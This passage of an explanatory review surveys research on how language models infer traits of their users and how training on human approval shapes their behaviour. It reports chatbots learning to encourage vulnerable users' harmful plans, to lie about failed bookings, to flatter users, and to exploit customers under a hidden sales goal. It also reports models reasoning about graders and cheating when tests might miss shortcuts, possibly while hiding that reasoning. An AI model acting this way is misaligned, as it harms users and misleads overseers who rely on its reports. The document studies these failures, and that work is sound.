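For traits with a few possible values, Garg uses accuracy instead of R². He sets the ceiling to 1, the maximum, because the real ceiling can't be estimated. The headroom for gender is then 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, and the better probe recovers (0.94 − 0.92) / 0.08, or about a quarter of it. One more percentage point of accuracy would raise that to three eighths. Garg relies on the direct comparison for user traits because the fraction is unstable when the headroom is this small.

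He applied the method to other well-known probes, and some passed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger could also tell correct Spanish translations from incorrect ones, with 97 per cent accuracy. A wording classifier trained on the same number statements did no better than chance on the translations, so the probes must have picked up something the two sets of statements share besides their wording.

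The conversations with role-played users can't provide evidence like this, because they were written to reveal the users' traits. Garg says his result shows only that the published accuracies can't establish that the chatbot has a model of its user, not that it lacks one. He thinks a proper test would need conversations whose wording doesn't cue the trait. Some clues must remain, because a model's activations can't contain more information about a person than the conversation does. But a test could use clues that a word counter can't learn from its training examples and that a model could interpret from general knowledge. If all the teenagers in the training data mention homework, for instance, the test could include one who has just got braces and isn't allowed to chew gum.

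A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a simple world described by two coordinates and passed it through networks of different sizes. Once a network had about 100 units, a probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly even if the network's weights were random. To tell trained networks from random ones, the researchers reversed the prediction and measured how much of the variation in the activations the coordinates explained. In networks with 1,024 units, the coordinates explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the best trained version and about 20 per cent in the random one. Pretrained vision models fell in between. Kutluozen and colleagues didn't test language models, so their result is a reason to distrust high probe scores in general, but it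 isn't evidence about user traits in particular.

### Inferences that show in later answers

Another approach starts from a model's behaviour. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for "the exchange rate with the U.S. dollar", a model may answer with the rate for the euro. It has treated the user as someone who lives in France, although she may be a tourist from Brazil. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a laboratory that develops tools for inspecting AI systems, call such an inference a revealed belief. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, they set out to predict these beliefs from a model's activations.

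The researchers first wrote background descriptions that revealed users' traits, in 80 categories such as age group and how often someone exercises. They paired these with questions whose answers should depend on the trait and kept only the cases where the model's answers matched the trait, which left up to 109,000 examples. They used these to train a decoder, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about the user in words.

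The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The decoder correctly identified the user's gender from Llama-3.1-8B's activations 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the researchers asked the model directly. Neither figure is much better than tossing a coin, and both are far below the 94 per cent that Chen and colleagues' probe achieved on role-played users. The models and methods differ, but much of the gap is probably because real people don't write to reveal their gender.

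To find out which gender the model attributed to the user, Choi and colleagues asked it to write an imaginary obituary or a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life. The decoder agreed with the model's answer in 73 per cent of cases, more often than it agreed with the user's actual gender, as it should if it was reading an inference that the model had made. A probe trained on users' actual genders matched the model's answers less well than the decoder did.

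This result covers one trait in one small model. Choi and colleagues couldn't find suitable questions for other traits or for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, because the questions themselves biased the answers. When they asked the smaller model to write a story about the user, for example, the main character was almost always a woman.

They also tested whether the model used the information the decoder read. They altered the activations until the decoder identified a different trait, then checked whether the model's answers changed to match. Decoders that read a single middle layer of the network were often good at identifying traits, but using them to alter the activations didn't reliably change the answers. Changing the answers reliably required a decoder that read all the layers at once. A trait may be easy to decode at a point in the network where altering it has little effect on the model's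 output.

Later that year, in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a more general tool to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. The tool also revealed hidden inferences about users.

If a model keeps track of the current user, its inferences should change when a different person starts typing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a test of this on Llama-3.2 3B, a small model. The age group decoded by probes usually changed within about one turn, and changed immediately if the text announced a new user. The effect of the announcement suggests that the model responds to more than the style of the latest message. But an announcement that stated the new user's age would also have given the probe a verbal clue.

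### Editing the model's picture of its user

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a compact summary of the user that they could read and edit. They asked a language model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, covering 13 traits such as gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI. They varied the phrasing and the order of the options, and averaged the answers. These averages described how the model represented the user, accurately or not.

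They then ran two copies of the model. One copy received the conversation and the other received only a question about the user. The summary passed between them as follows:

v = A h

h′ = h₂ + B v

The 4,096 numbers in h are the first copy's activations at the end of the conversation. The matrix A compresses them into v, which has 128 numbers, and the matrix B turns v into a change to h₂, the second copy's activations. Training adjusted A and B until the second copy gave nearly the same answers as a model given the conversation. The second copy never received the conversation, so anything it got right about that user had to come through the 128 numbers.

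To change a trait such as gender, Holmov and colleagues took the average v for users the model treated as men and the average for those it treated as women. They added the difference between these averages to the activations through B and asked the questions again. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits flipped 78 per cent of the answers, compared with 21 per cent for edits of the same size based on the raw activations and 13 per cent for random edits. The advantage over raw activations was smaller in two other models of similar size, at 23 percentage points in OLMo-3-7B and 13 in Qwen3-8B.

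This is stronger evidence than a probe score, because the edits changed what the model did. But the changed answers were about the user, and Holmov and colleagues had trained the summary to reproduce those answers, which gave it an advantage over the raw activations in this test. The 78 per cent doesn't measure how often an edit would change the model's help with a task. Holmov and colleagues give a few examples in which an edit did, including a different film recommendation and a story with a protagonist of the other gender. They also found that a model's inference about the user's intent affects whether it refuses a request.

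The edits weren't very selective. Changing one trait also flipped an average of 37 per cent of the answers about the other 12. Some of this spillover may reflect associations the model learned from text, such as the one between education and income. The edits that made a user seem better-intentioned, more trusting, more tolerant of errors and friendlier also pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (where 1 means the same direction). The model may have a single representation of how well disposed the user is and use it to answer all four questions.

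This result is discouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to have only a limited model of the instructor. A designer might want the assistant to track whether the instructor trusts its figures, because that affects how much she will check them, and to ignore everything else about her character. If the assistant stores her trust as part of a general impression of her, the designer may be unable to keep the information about trust without the rest of the impression.

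Only about 20 per cent of the summary was specific to the individual user, and the rest described a default person who was the same for everyone. According to the probes, this person was a middle-income, apolitical European man in a neutral mood with good intentions, though only the good intentions came out with high confidence. The default resembles the average, reasonable person whom OpenAI wants its assistant to assume, but nobody chose to make the default a European man. Holmov and colleagues think it probably reflects the real conversations in their data.

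Holmov and colleagues also compared two ways of training probes. They trained one set on artificial prompts, which began with a greeting and a cue to the user's trait, followed by an unrelated task. These probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations. (The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to each value of a trait and has a maximum of 1.) Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on those and 0.72 on the artificial prompts. The researchers conclude that a trait planted by a researcher and a trait the model infers for itself may look quite different inside the model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the correct answer was the trait in the cue for the artificial prompts, but the model's own assessment of the user for the natural conversations. Even so, a probe that works on planted traits can't be relied on to find inferred ones.

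### The same task from different people

All these studies looked inside open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the leading commercial systems. Outsiders usually can't inspect the activations of commercial models, but they and auditors can change who appears to be asking and see whether the output changes.

In *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested 280 user identities in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which shows the model a logged-in user's email address. They also added a file with the user's name and occupation or employer. A quarter of the identities were well-known people in AI, and another quarter were invented people with the same employers. The rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary members of the public.

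Each identity was attached to the same four tasks. The model had to say what it would do in an ethical dilemma and how confident it was that it would do so. It also had to estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade another answer out of ten, and respond to requests that might be harmful. For at least the first three tasks, the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

On average, the well-known people in AI made only a small difference. Compared with ordinary users, they lowered the model's confidence in its own predicted actions by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving a problem by 1.5 points, and its grades by 0.11 out of ten. The invented colleagues had a similar but smaller effect, so part of the difference came from the employer's name.

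For a few people, the effect was much larger. When the person asking was Amanda Askell, who co-wrote Claude's constitution, the model's confidence in its predicted actions was five points lower, a shift nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary identities. The most extreme of 280 people would typically be about three standard deviations from the average by chance, so this shift is hard to dismiss as noise. The model was also 7.3 points less suspicious of her borderline requests and 14 points more suspicious of those from the linguist Emily Bender. Opposite shifts like these partly cancel out in an average.

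Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies. Her name lowered the confidence of 22 models, 16 of them significantly. When they repeated the study with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, AI safety researchers' names again produced most of the largest shifts, but Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first and Askell 45th. Different models evidently respond to different people, so a study that tests one famous name could miss most of the effect.

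The models rarely mentioned the user in their reasoning. Another language model checked 14,066 trials from the main experiment and found explicit signs that the model had recognised the user in 118 of them (0.84 per cent). Anthropic provides only a summary of the reasoning for the Sonnet models in that experiment, so the check may have missed some. Across the 24 models, explicit mentions became rarer in newer versions. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising Askell in 30 per cent of cases. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than three per cent, although their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 per cent.

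These results show that information about the person affects how current models do tasks that don't call for it, but not that the models represent anyone's beliefs, feelings or weaknesses. A name may simply lead a model to produce the kind of text in which that name usually appears, and text by and about alignment researchers contains a lot of doubt about what AI systems will do. A defender of thin goal inference could add that who is asking is a fact about the situation. If someone who trains Claude asks how confident it is, she is probably testing it, and a more cautious answer may be appropriate. The models seldom mentioned being tested, but they also seldom mentioned the user, even when information about the user affected their answers, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.

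Zhong and colleagues think it is unlikely that any company deliberately trained its models to treat particular researchers differently. The shifts differ in that respect from those in experiments where training on users' ratings led models to treat vulnerable people differently.

### Whether the task is stored apart from the person

If a model stored the task and the person separately, a designer might be able to restrict what the model represents about the person without making it worse at the task. Research on function vectors suggests that simple tasks, at least, have a compact representation of their own.

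In 2023, Eric Todd and colleagues gave language models short lists of examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They looked for the attention heads (the components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that did most to convey which task the examples illustrated. A small number of heads accounted for much of the effect. The researchers averaged each of these heads' outputs over many prompts and summed the averages to make a function vector. When they inserted the vector for opposites while a model was processing a new word without examples, the model often produced the word's opposite. Because inserting the vector changed the model's output, it was a representation the model could use, not only one a probe could read.

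People usually tell an assistant what to do instead of giving it a list of examples. Guy Davidson and colleagues showed in 2025 that function vectors can also be extracted from short written instructions. But these vectors depended on partly different model components than the vectors extracted from examples of the same tasks. A model may therefore not store "find the opposite" in one place, which would make it harder to separate the task from everything else.

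Holmov and colleagues' summary carried information about a person into a copy of the model that had not seen the person's request, much as a function vector carries a task into a text that needn't mention any person. Researchers can evidently move some of each kind of information without the other. This doesn't show that the two are independent while a model is working, because the function vector studies didn't vary who was asking, and Holmov and colleagues didn't check whether their edits altered the model's representation of the task.

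Researchers could test this by extracting one function vector for "summarise this contract" from conversations with lawyers and another from conversations with tenants. If the two vectors were almost the same, and editing the user's apparent occupation left them unchanged, it would be reasonable to think that the model stores the task separately from the person. If they differed, the model might have included information about the person in its representation of the task. That could be helpful, because a tenant and a lawyer probably want different summaries.

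Even a clear separation in this experiment might not extend to instructions that rest on a mistake. The opposite of "hot" is the same whoever asks for it, but after someone has swapped the folders, the purpose of "Delete folder A" depends on where the instructor thinks the old backup is. None of the 13 traits that Holmov and colleagues studied is a belief of that kind. A model could represent the instructor's age, income and mood in detail without representing that she last saw the old backup in folder A.

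## What training on human approval has done to models

A model may represent its user's age, income or mood but make little use of them. According to the incentive argument, it will use them more once people's ratings become the reward, because treating people differently can then earn higher ratings. Researchers have tested this prediction mainly on small models and simulated users. Two companies have also reported results from training chatbots on the public's reactions.

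### An experiment with simulated users

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that had already had safety training. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening prompts, so none had to be repeated.

In each round of training, the chatbot responded to a sample of the openings, and a language model playing the user rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs down. An algorithm called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) then adjusted the chatbot to make responses like the thumbs-up ones more likely and responses like the thumbs-down ones less likely. The adjusted chatbot started the next round, and training continued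 until the ratings levelled off.

There were four settings, and the chatbot learned something harmful in each.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Therapy talk** | A user tempted by drink, gambling, theft or violence wants encouragement | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| **Booking** | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking went through, talk the user out of it, or ignore the error |
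| **Advice on actions** | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| **Politics** | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more tickets. The chatbot, which had been trained on human approval, called her plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

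The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original chatbot had shown almost none of it outside the advice setting. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. But they chose settings where they expected trouble, and they admit that some details are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful step in the advice setting had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly.

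### Two users in a hundred

In these runs, every user's feedback rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group, who still rewarded it, and others who preferred sound advice. They gave the chatbot notes about each user, written as if from earlier sessions. The notes described vulnerable users as, for example, gullible or too reliant on the chatbot, and made the others seem independent.

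Even when only two per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else. The researchers also trained a version with ten per cent vulnerable users and showed it the same fictional restaurant owner twice, changing only his character traits. It urged him to take drugs in one case and helped him resist them in the other.

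The incentive argument predicts this pattern. In the earlier calculation, targeting such a small group was worthwhile only if the system rarely mistook other people for members, and here the notes made such mistakes easy to avoid.

### Safeguards and tests that missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data.

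They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried several versions of this filter, including a stricter five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced the harm, but none worked well in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The judge often let this through, although it could see that the booking had failed and had been told that the user could not see this.

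Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, mostly missed the change. In one test, the chatbot answers quiz questions with and without a hint about which answer the user believes. In another, it comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, and the test measures whether the comments become kinder when the user claims to like the work. Scores often barely moved after training, even when every user had given exploitable feedback. When two per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored the same as before training.

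The tests probably missed the harmful behavior because they include nobody like the vulnerable users. A person who answers a quiz question wrongly doesn't seem gullible in the way the notes described. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, though nobody planted this one. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but didn't make the therapy chatbot much less harmful, so a developer who relied on the tests could have concluded that the safeguard worked.

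### A cue or a mind

The experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to treat vulnerable people worse. It's weaker evidence that the model represents their minds, because the experimenters had written the vulnerability into the notes. The model could have learned to give encouragement whenever the notes contained words like "gullible", without representing what gullible people believe or feel.

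Williams and colleagues tried other ways for the chatbot to tell the users apart, this time with half of them vulnerable.

| How the two groups differed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Notes linked vulnerable users with red and the others with blue | The chatbot learned to target faster than with character traits |
| No notes, but vulnerable users' messages clearly sought an excuse | It again learned faster |
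| No notes, and messages that were hard to tell apart | It struggled after one message but not after two |
| Identical opening messages | It behaved harmfully with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others |

Wearing a lucky red armband doesn't make anyone easier to manipulate, so the colour version shows that a model can target people without representing their vulnerability. Williams and colleagues suggest that the chatbot learned more slowly from the word "gullible" because its safety training made it more careful with such users, so it tried fewer harmful responses. If so, the chatbot did respond to the word's meaning, but at first in a way that protected the user.

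The version with identical openings is closest to modelling a person, because the chatbot had to say something and see how the user reacted. But the chatbot could also have used the reaction as a simple cue, and it often misread reactions. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, a system that wrongly targeted 20 per cent of ordinary users would lose reward if only two per cent of people were vulnerable.

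The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. In one example, it wrote that the user depended heavily on its guidance and that it planned to exploit this. More often, it argued that the harmful advice would be good for the user. The user's dependence was already in the notes, so the chatbot could have repeated it from there, and the prompt included several demands that it explain its motives. Its explanations resemble reasoning about a person, but they may not reflect how the model chose its answer.

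A further experiment could test whether a chatbot has learned to react to a word or to model the person. After training it on notes that describe people as gullible, researchers could introduce a vulnerable user whose notes record only that she has twice lent money to strangers she met online, and a sceptical user whose notes describe her brother as gullible. A chatbot that reacts only to the word would probably encourage the sceptic and treat the lender like anyone else.

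A chatbot might pass that test with only a broad category for gullible people. If it had a full model of a user's mind, it should also be able to predict how she would react outside the task, such as whether she would believe a fake email from her bank. Researchers could look for a representation of gullibility in the chatbot's activations, suppress it, and check whether the advice and the prediction about the email both change. If only the advice changed, the chatbot would have a trigger for bad behaviour rather than a general picture of the user.

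Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour generalised across settings. For example, a chatbot trained on advice about actions also lied in the booking setting. But this doesn't show that the chatbot had formed a model of the user that it could apply elsewhere.

### Larger models and subtler signs

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings using 11 open chatbots with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were vulnerable. In therapy talk, the notes stated the vulnerability as before. In the advice and politics settings, the chatbot had to infer it from cues in a message's wording, such as how much the writer seemed to want approval. For each chatbot, the researchers measured how much more harmfully it treated vulnerable users than the others.

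Larger models targeted vulnerable users less in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and targeting), but more in the advice setting (0.81) and in politics (0.72).

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Once the notes also stated the vulnerability and the two groups wrote in the same style, larger models were less harmful than smaller ones, much as in therapy talk. They conclude that larger models respond more protectively to a stated vulnerability but are better at noticing and exploiting an unstated one.

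If that is right, keeping descriptions of people out of the prompt may do little to protect them, because it would remove the statements that make larger models careful but leave the tone that those models exploit. That also suggests the models can detect something more general than a keyword, although an approval-seeking tone is still a feature of the text.

The study also shows that training on approval doesn't always make a model harmful. Asking the user a question raised ratings in both the therapy and advice settings, so a chatbot could please vulnerable users without encouraging them. Two much larger models without safety training targeted vulnerable therapy users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, so safety training, not just size, seems to have protected the larger chatbots.

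The training method probably matters too. Williams and colleagues kept only the highest- and lowest-rated conversations from a large batch, so a rare harmful response could become a training example if it greatly pleased a user. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five responses to the same prompt, a method that mostly reinforces what a model already tends to write. They think this is why safety training gave more protection in their experiment.

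These findings may not apply to today's leading models, because the chatbots were small and several years old. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the effect of size continues in much larger models.

### Current models with a hidden sales target

More recent models can evidently use a person's weakness if someone gives them a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they recorded which of two options a model normally recommended, then told it to promote the other without the customer's knowledge. In one case, an airline customer short of money was choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The model had recommended the refund every time, but when secretly told to promote the voucher, it recommended that instead and gave her shortage of money as the reason.

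Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option they had to sell. The nine open models did so in 54 per cent of replies, compared with 14 per cent when they had no goal. Three Gemini models did so in about 87 to 91 per cent of replies. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, did so in no more than 2.1 per cent.

The researchers then compared customers whose messages differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". In the open models, the sales goal increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation to push the option. The increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for customers with plenty, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. But it was 3.4 points smaller for customers who didn't understand the subject than for those who did. Having nobody to talk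 to made no difference to the increase.

The models mostly used situations that supply an easy argument, such as being short of money, whereas a swindler who was good at judging people would probably look for someone ignorant and alone. The models seem to have been fitting a sales pitch to a sentence more than estimating how easily someone could be led. The two language models that labelled the replies agreed only moderately on what counted as exploitation, so small differences deserve some caution.

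The models did this because of an instruction, and Jiang and colleagues didn't train them on customers' ratings. Their result shows that many current models can exploit a stated weakness, and training on approval could reward this. GPT-6.1-sol's behaviour shows that a capable model needn't exploit the weakness, at least when the only pressure is an instruction.

### Hearts from real users

Researchers at Meta trained a chatbot on users' approval (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). People can add a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to a message from Meta AI, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, then trained the chatbot on its predictions alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

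The researchers compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts from real users. Giving hearts a small weight in training increased them by 9.7 per cent, and a larger weight increased them by 28 per cent. Because hearts are rare, the larger increase amounts to about one extra heart for every 3,600 messages. The larger weight also came with a 16 per cent fall in the helpfulness score.

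The chatbot became more cheerful and began to say goodbye too often. People often add a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent in the version that gave hearts the most weight. The chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a person who was still typing.

Saying goodbye is another surface feature that earns approval, and a chatbot can do it without modelling the person. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where some users may well be lonely. The reward model's input included up to ten turns of conversation, so it could have rewarded the chatbot for treating some people differently. But Han and colleagues compared types of conversation and did not compare vulnerable users with others. Their study confirms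 that training on real approval changes a model's behaviour, but it does not establish whether such training teaches a model to target particular people.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

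The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

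OpenAI's checks failed in much the same way as the tests in the simulated experiment. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI decided to release the update. Users' approval therefore helped both to shape the update and to justify its release.

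The episode is better evidence than a simulation that the problem can reach the public. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. A model can also agree with everyone without knowing who is easily led. The closest thing to evidence that personal information played a role is OpenAI's remark that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that this happened broadly.

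### Raters the model knows nothing about

Developers train models on ratings from paid annotators more often than on ratings from users. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training on annotators' ratings can make a model better at convincing people it is right without improving its accuracy as much. Their study covered factual questions and programming and used human evaluators, and Williams and colleagues cite it as support for their own simulations.

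These annotators usually judge someone else's conversation, so a model has little basis for telling them apart. Williams and colleagues point out that annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because they reveal something about who they are. Otherwise, to mislead an annotator, a model may need only habits that work on most people, such as giving a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

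*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) distinguishes hallucination from deception when a model trained to persuade makes something up. The distinction matters here because a model can mislead someone by being confidently wrong, without representing what that person believes. The paper also covers persuasion that distorts or coerces.

### Training on results that a program can check

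When a program checks the results, such as by running tests on code, the reward usually doesn't depend on the instructor's opinion. But learning how the checking works can still help the model get a higher reward.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that as o3, a reasoning model, was trained to improve its abilities, its written reasoning referred more and more to how its work might be graded or monitored. OpenAI calls this "metagaming", after players who use knowledge from outside a game to decide what to do in it. For example, the reasoning might discuss whether hidden tests would catch a shortcut in the model's code. Metagaming became more common in tests of both ability and alignment, including in some tasks where the model's reasoning did not get longer overall. Newer models showed the same trend.

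Metagaming isn't harmful in itself, though in many of OpenAI's alignment tests the model's rate of misconduct rose or stayed high as metagaming increased. It can lead a model to replace the instructor's purpose with the grader's criteria. If she asks for a working program, for example, the model may consider only what the tests will check. It may then do the job well when the tests match her purpose, and cheat when it expects them to miss something.

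A model can pay close attention to a grader without modelling the instructor, because the grader may be only software. Predicting which inputs a test will try doesn't require knowing what the instructor believes or feels. The model was often vague or mistaken about what was grading it. It used words like "watchers" for whatever might be checking its work, and it confused training with evaluation. In the few conversations from ordinary use where OpenAI confirmed metagaming, the model showed no awareness of its actual situation.

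A model that has learned to work out what a grader will reward could do the same with an instructor who sets its task and rates the result, and the answer might depend on her mood or how easily she is flattered. OpenAI's findings don't show a model doing this, but they do suggest that training on checkable results may leave a model with the habit of looking for whatever decides its reward. That habit could matter if a developer later adds users' ratings to the training.

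That habit may also become harder to see. In one of OpenAI's tests, metagaming and misconduct had almost disappeared from the written reasoning and behaviour of the released model. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI is still working on how to tell which happened.

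## Whether a system is safer knowing more or less about the person

If training can teach a model to exploit what it infers about people, one remedy is to build systems that infer less. But an assistant that can't detect whether it is talking to a frightened child or a bored adult can't take special care of the child. Those who favor limiting what systems can infer are mainly researchers worried that future systems could outwit their overseers. Other safety researchers, along with companies whose chatbots already talk to people in crisis, argue for systems that can infer more.

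### Approval as evidence

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant argue that their field should put more effort into systems that don't model people at all. They define a human model as any model of human preferences, thinking or behaviour, including one that only predicts what people will approve of, so even a limited model of the person who set the task would count.

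In one thought experiment, an advanced AI is asked to design a transit system for a new city. Its builders aren't certain that it is safe, so they first run it on invented data and inspect the results. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. If the system knows only about transport, it can make a design look good mainly by making it good. If it also knows what people find convincing, it could make a poor design look good by presenting it persuasively.

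Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 60 per cent of a system's designs are good, and that the builders approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the builders, suppose they also approve 20 per cent of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is then

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08) ≈ 0.87

Now suppose a system that knows what convinces the builders gets 80 per cent of its bad designs approved. The probability falls to

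0.54 / (0.54 + 0.32) ≈ 0.63

For approval to mean as much as before, about 86 per cent of the second system's designs would have to be good.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers instead of the subject, so that a high score reveals less about what she knows. They accept that leaving out human models wouldn't remove the problem. If the builders reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again, they may end up with a design whose flaws they can't see. But this process selects for deception only once per redesign, whereas a system that models its judges can search for convincing designs all the time.

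### When something else has gone wrong

A human model could also make an ordinary programming error more dangerous. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a system built for one limited task that, because of a bug, pursues some objective without limit. They would prefer that objective to be about solving puzzles than about human preferences. If it were about human preferences, a plus sign mistakenly changed to a minus could make the system pursue whatever people most want to avoid. Outsiders can also threaten a system that accurately represents human values and cares about them, by threatening the people it cares about.

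Their argument about manipulation applies most directly to assistants. A system with a good psychological model of people can predict which mistakes they will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to its behaviour. A small fault might then be enough to make the system manipulate them.

Two further risks depend on how closely the model resembles a person. The model might be conscious, which raises the danger of mindcrime. Predicting people, who pursue goals, might also produce a component that pursues goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase the second risk only slightly.

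Besides manipulation and conscious models, Arbital's Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy describes some risks that don't require the system to be hostile. A system that acts on what people mean has a very complicated goal, which is harder to train and more likely to break. A system that extrapolates what someone would want might harm her just by asking her about it. In Arbital's example, the system tells her that a much wiser version of herself would want her to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, and asks whether she finds the argument valid. Programmers might also be tempted to misuse a system that made their every wish come true without effort on their part.

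The most ordinary risk on the list is that users stop checking. Suppose a system misreads one instruction in ten, and a careful user catches nine out of ten misreadings before they do harm. One instruction in 100 then goes wrong. If a better system misreads only one in 100 but the user no longer checks, the same share still goes wrong. Arbital warns that people might let a system do whatever it thinks they meant once it is right 99 per cent of the time, even though the stakes require 99.999999 per cent.

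This last risk is a weak argument for knowing less about people in particular, because a system that interpreted instructions better by knowing more about tasks would make its users just as complacent. The argument about manipulation applies more specifically to knowledge of people, since knowing about version control or train timetables doesn't help a system predict which of its actions a person will fail to notice.

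### Whether ignorance would only hide the fault

Paul Christiano's objection to the behaviorist genie, in the comments on Arbital, applies to all of these arguments about faults. If thinking about people is enough to make a system dangerous, the system already has what he called a "super scary bug". On that view, its makers should find the bug instead of relying on the system's ignorance of people.

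Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about undiscovered bugs, but they conclude that a system is safer knowing less about people. If nobody can rule out a serious fault, it matters how much harm a faulty system can do, and one that knows little about people has fewer ways to deceive them. Limiting what a system knows is therefore useful even after it has been checked carefully.

The comparison holds only if the system stays ignorant of people. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, raised this problem in a 2021 debate with Garrabrant about human models. He mostly accepted that a system which knew only science and engineering would be safer if it was somewhat more intelligent than people. But a far more intelligent system with goals of its own might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people quickly and turn against them.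 Its earlier good behaviour would have shown only that it didn't yet know enough to do harm. Garrabrant agreed that ignorance was not a permanent solution, but he hoped it might keep a system safe long enough to do some useful scientific work.

### What overseers reveal about themselves

Shah disagreed with Garrabrant mainly about oversight. He first argued that how much a system models people depends mostly on its purpose, and much less on whether people train it. A system built to do physics needs little information about people, while one built to do marketing needs a lot.

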